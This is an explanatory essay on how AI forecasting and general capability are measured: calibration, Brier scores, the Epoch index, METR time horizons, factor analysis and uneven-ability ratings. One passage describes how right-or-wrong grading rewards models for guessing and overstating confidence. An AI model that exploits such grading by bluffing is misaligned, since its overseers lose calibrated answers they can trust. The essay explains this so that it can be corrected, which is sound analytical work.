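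Jeffrey Liang built the winning system. He estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat the systems of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months.

Metaculus also compares AI systems with ten of its professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the claim that AI now forecasts as well as experts applies only to the best systems.

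The two results are compatible, because the winner of a cup with hundreds of entrants has usually been lucky as well as good. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post in the newsletter Telling the Future, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Its author, who has worked with the forecasting startup Preseen, nevertheless thinks AI agents are now close to human performance, mainly because they can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

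These scores measure whole systems, each of which combines one or more language models with searches and instructions. Two developers can build forecasters of quite different accuracy from the same model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. A tester measuring how well an AI's beliefs match the world therefore has to specify whether "the AI" includes the search engine.

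The same post describes a gap in conditional forecasting that matters more for action. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one thing if another happens, such as the chance of a late delivery if the van takes the tunnel. A planner needs such forecasts to choose between routes, because an unconditional forecast of how many vans will be late today doesn't help with that choice. About a year before the post, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told the post's author that they expected gradual improvement but still thought the systems were weaker than superforecasters.

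### Accuracy, calibration and profit

The ranking of AI systems depends on which score is used, even for one set of forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested language models on questions from prediction markets and ranked them by Brier score, calibration error and the money they would have made, and the three rankings differed. The Brier scores all lay between 0.18 and 0.22, not far below the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. The leading commercial models had about the same Brier score as the market prices, but better calibration and returns.

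The study measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between forecast and frequency:

expected calibration error = Σ(n_k/n)|p_k − o_k|

As in Murphy's formula, the event happens on a share o_k of the n_k occasions with a forecast of p_k. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day has an error of 0. A forecaster who says 90% on every rainy day and 20% on every dry day has an error of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.17. The second forecaster gets the worse score despite being the only one who can tell rainy days from dry ones.

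A system with more accurate beliefs can also make less profit. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a bet that pays £1 if it happens costs 60p. System A estimates the chance at 59% and system B at 90%. A's estimate is closer to the truth and will have the better average Brier score. But A's estimate is below the 60% implied by the price, so A bets against the event and loses 10p per bet on average, while B bets on it and gains 10p.

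The newspaper's account of the Metaculus Cup includes a case where tournament results and profit differed. Preseen did not reach the top five, yet one of its developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck and bold betting may explain much of it.

Training can also make a model less well calibrated. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it trains a language model to give accurate probabilities for the next word, but later training often rewards only right answers. A model that says it is 70% sure of its answer to a maths question then gets the same reward as if it had said 99%, whether the answer is right or wrong. A developer can restore the incentive for calibration by subtracting a Brier penalty, calculated from the model's stated confidence, from the reward.

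Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that right-or-wrong grading also rewards guessing. Suppose an exam has 100 questions with four options each, and a blank answer earns nothing. Model A knows 60 answers and leaves the other 40 blank. Model B knows 55 and guesses the other 45, getting about 11 of them right, so it scores about 66 to Model A's 60.

| | Points for right answers only | With ⅓ point off for each wrong answer |
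|---|---|---|
| Model A, which leaves blanks | 60 | 60 |
| Model B, which guesses | 66 | 55 |

Developers who choose the model with the higher score in the first column will pick the less knowledgeable model, which guesses when it is unsure. The penalty in the second column makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's credence in its best answer is above c ÷ (1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%. The reward for guessing affects capability ratings directly, because many of them are averages of right-or-wrong exam scores.

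### How the general ratings work

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI explains that it links the index to each benchmark by a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched letter S:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (index − d)))

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty, the index at which a model is expected to score 50%, and s is how steeply scores rise around that point. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an index of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 88%. The fitting procedure estimates the difficulty of every benchmark together with the ability of every model, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

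Epoch rates GPT-4, from 2023, at 125.8 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. In September 2026, it listed OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra at 167. The index has no natural zero, unlike the ratio scale that Gamez hoped for. Adding 100 to every model's index and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores the same, so we can't conclude from these figures that Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4.

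METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, rates each model by its time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, compared with about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

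A time horizon is easier to interpret than an abstract index, but it also depends on a choice of success rate. A user who needs reliable work may care about tasks the model completes 80% of the time. Suppose model A completes half of eight-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, while model B completes half of four-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks. A's horizon is twice B's at the 50% level but half of B's at the 80% level. The models' ranking depends on the required success rate, much as the ranking of weather forecasters depends on the choice of threshold.

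### Whether better forecasters rate higher

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) ranks models by the Brier scores of their forecasts of events in a simulated world, and compares their forecasting accuracy with the Epoch index. At its first forecast horizon, the rank correlation between the two was 0.634, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.681 for the original ForecastBench, with real events and 23 models.

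If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.681 means that the model with the higher index is also the better forecaster in about three pairs out of four. With only 23 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.85. The connection is real but could be anywhere from modest to strong, and even at 0.85 the index would rank many pairs of similar models in the wrong order.

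Release dates may explain much of the correlation between forecasting and coding ability. Suppose that each ability depends on a model's year of release and on unrelated peculiarities of the model. If the year accounts for four fifths of the variation in each ability, the correlation between them across all the models will be 0.8. Among models from the same year it will be zero, so a buyer choosing between this year's models will learn nothing about coding from the forecasting scores. Larger models with more training may likewise improve at both for separate reasons.

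*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models, as rated by the Epoch index, did worse on some forecasts of quantities. The researchers asked each model for five values per forecast. The model was to give the outcome a 10% chance of falling below the lowest value and a 90% chance of falling below the highest. They graded these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which treats "the outcome will be at most z" as a separate yes-or-no forecast for every possible value z and adds up the Brier penalties.

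This score can catch mistakes that a single yes-or-no question misses. For example, a depot usually gets 100 to 200 parcels a day, but today it gets 1,000. Model A had assigned a 100% chance to 200 parcels. Model B had assigned a 30% chance to 100 parcels, 40% to 200 and 30% to 1,000.

| | Brier score for "more than 150 parcels?" | Penalty over all possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 800 |
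| Model B | 0.09 | 401 |

A ranks first on the single question because it was correctly sure that the number would be above 150. But A had ruled out the extreme outcome, and the depot that relied on its forecast would have had far too few vans. Lower is better in both columns, so B ranks first on the second score.

The reversal comes from which mistakes the questions expose, not from a faulty scoring rule, since both scores are proper. The study can't establish why the higher-rated models do worse, because the index rises with release date and also varies with the kind of later training, model design and developer practices. Any or several of these could be responsible. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that beliefs become more accurate in every respect as a model's general rating rises.

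### One factor or several

A single rating makes more sense if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model's rank on one coding test predicts its rank in another field nearly as well as it predicts its rank on a second coding test. Epoch built an index with a single scale for this reason.

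Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. It mentions METR's time horizons and FrontierMath as benchmarks on which current models differ, although the overall correlation between the two is high. The index also correlates strongly with the individual benchmarks, partly because it is calculated from their scores.

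Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many hidden quantities would explain such a pattern of correlations, but they haven't agreed on the number. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues report in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2026) that Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and colleagues found one general factor. The answer can depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers include, because factor analysis describes the differences within a particular group.

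Benchmark scores could share a strong common factor even if models had no single general ability. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, a model's level in each is unrelated to its level in the others, and every benchmark draws on a random half of them. Any two benchmarks then share about 250 skills, and their scores have a correlation of about 0.5. Factor analysis of many such benchmarks would find one large factor, but it would come from the overlap between tests and not from a general ability in the models.

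The common cause might also lie outside the model. Zhou and colleagues describe a study by Ruan and colleagues in which the hidden quantities behind benchmark scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. A company with more money can buy more computing power, better data and more expert help, and these may improve a model's coding, history and forecasting in different ways. The company's budget would then predict all three, but making the model's beliefs about history more accurate wouldn't necessarily improve its code.

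Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace disagreements of this kind to two views of what intelligence is. Realists think it is one universal capacity that systems have to different degrees, and they tend to take high correlations as evidence for it. Pluralists think it consists of many capacities, each tied to a setting, and treat the common factor as a convenient summary. The same two views appear in the older debate about *g*, the general factor in human test scores.

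Pluralists include among their examples the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the direction and distance it has travelled. This method works well in a place without landmarks but would fail badly in a forest. Pluralists conclude that nobody can rank it against a method that relies on landmarks. A realist can reply that both methods solve the same problem of finding a path and differ only in how they carry out the solution. Pluralists answer that "finding a path" is a human description of what the ant does.

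Oldenburg and colleagues point out a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Testers can rank systems by capability without settling what counts as intelligent, because capability concerns a stated range of tasks. They can say that ants are better than most people at getting home across a featureless desert without claiming anything about intelligence in general. But to use the same rating to predict performance on unlisted tasks, they need something closer to realism.

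### Uneven abilities

An average hides weaknesses, and Fourati proposes to penalise them. He starts from an earlier rating by Hendrycks and colleagues, which scores a model from 0 to 100% in ten areas such as mathematics, vision and memory, and averages the results. GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 58%. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

average with exponent p = (mean of (each score)^p)^(1/p)

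The generalized mean is the ordinary average when p is 1, and it gives more weight to the lowest scores as p falls. For scores of 80% and 20%, the ordinary average is 50%, the average at p = 0 (the geometric mean, which has its own formula) is 40%, and the average at p = −1 is 32%. Fourati's final rating is the mean of these averages over all values of p from −1 to 1. It is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

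He penalises weak areas because he thinks abilities depend on one another, so a system that can't store new memories will fail at many tasks however much mathematics it knows. This is plausible for long projects, but less so for a route planner, which would lose marks for poor hearing even though it doesn't need to hear.

The measure also has a technical weakness in how it handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. To prevent this, Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A thousandth would give about 31% and a billionth about 8%, so the choice of this tiny number affects the rating more than most real improvements would. Fourati imagines a later model identical to GPT-5 except for a memory score of 30%. The ordinary average would rise only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean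 would rise from 16% to about 55%.

In further support of his 24%, Fourati notes that it is closer than the ordinary average of 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. But a model's score on any test depends on how hard the questions are, so easier puzzles could have produced scores closer to 58%.

Zhou and colleagues keep the abilities separate by rating how much of each one a test question demands, using written descriptions of the levels. Their 19 scales cover such things as verbal comprehension, attention and several kinds of knowledge. They also account for features that make a question hard for other reasons, such as its length, how unusual it is and how easy the answer is to guess. GPT-4o does the rating, and the researchers compare its ratings with people's.

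The researchers then plot how often a model succeeds as the demand for an ability rises, and use the curve to estimate the model's level. A percentage of right answers can't give this level, because 80% on easy questions may reflect less ability than 40% on hard ones. Unlike the results of factor analysis, the levels also don't depend on which other models the researchers tested. A second program, called an assessor, learns from the ratings to predict whether a model will succeed on a new question.

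Suppose two models plan deliveries. The first has level 5 in knowledge of the city and level 3 in planning, and the second has the reverse, so both average 4. A round of deliveries on familiar streets with many tight deadlines might require level 2 in knowledge and level 4 in planning, so the second model is more likely to manage it. A single delivery to an obscure address might require level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in planning, so the first is more likely to succeed. A tester with both scales can also find out whether a model failed because it lacked the facts or because it couldn't use them. Neither an average nor a measure of accuracy alone would show this.

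Someone still has to choose the scales. Zhou and colleagues took theirs from research on humans, animals and AI, and they acknowledge that every such list reflects its makers' culture. They also want people to understand the scales, so the list could omit an ability that people have no name for. If a delivery depended on such an ability, two models with the same profile might perform it quite differently.
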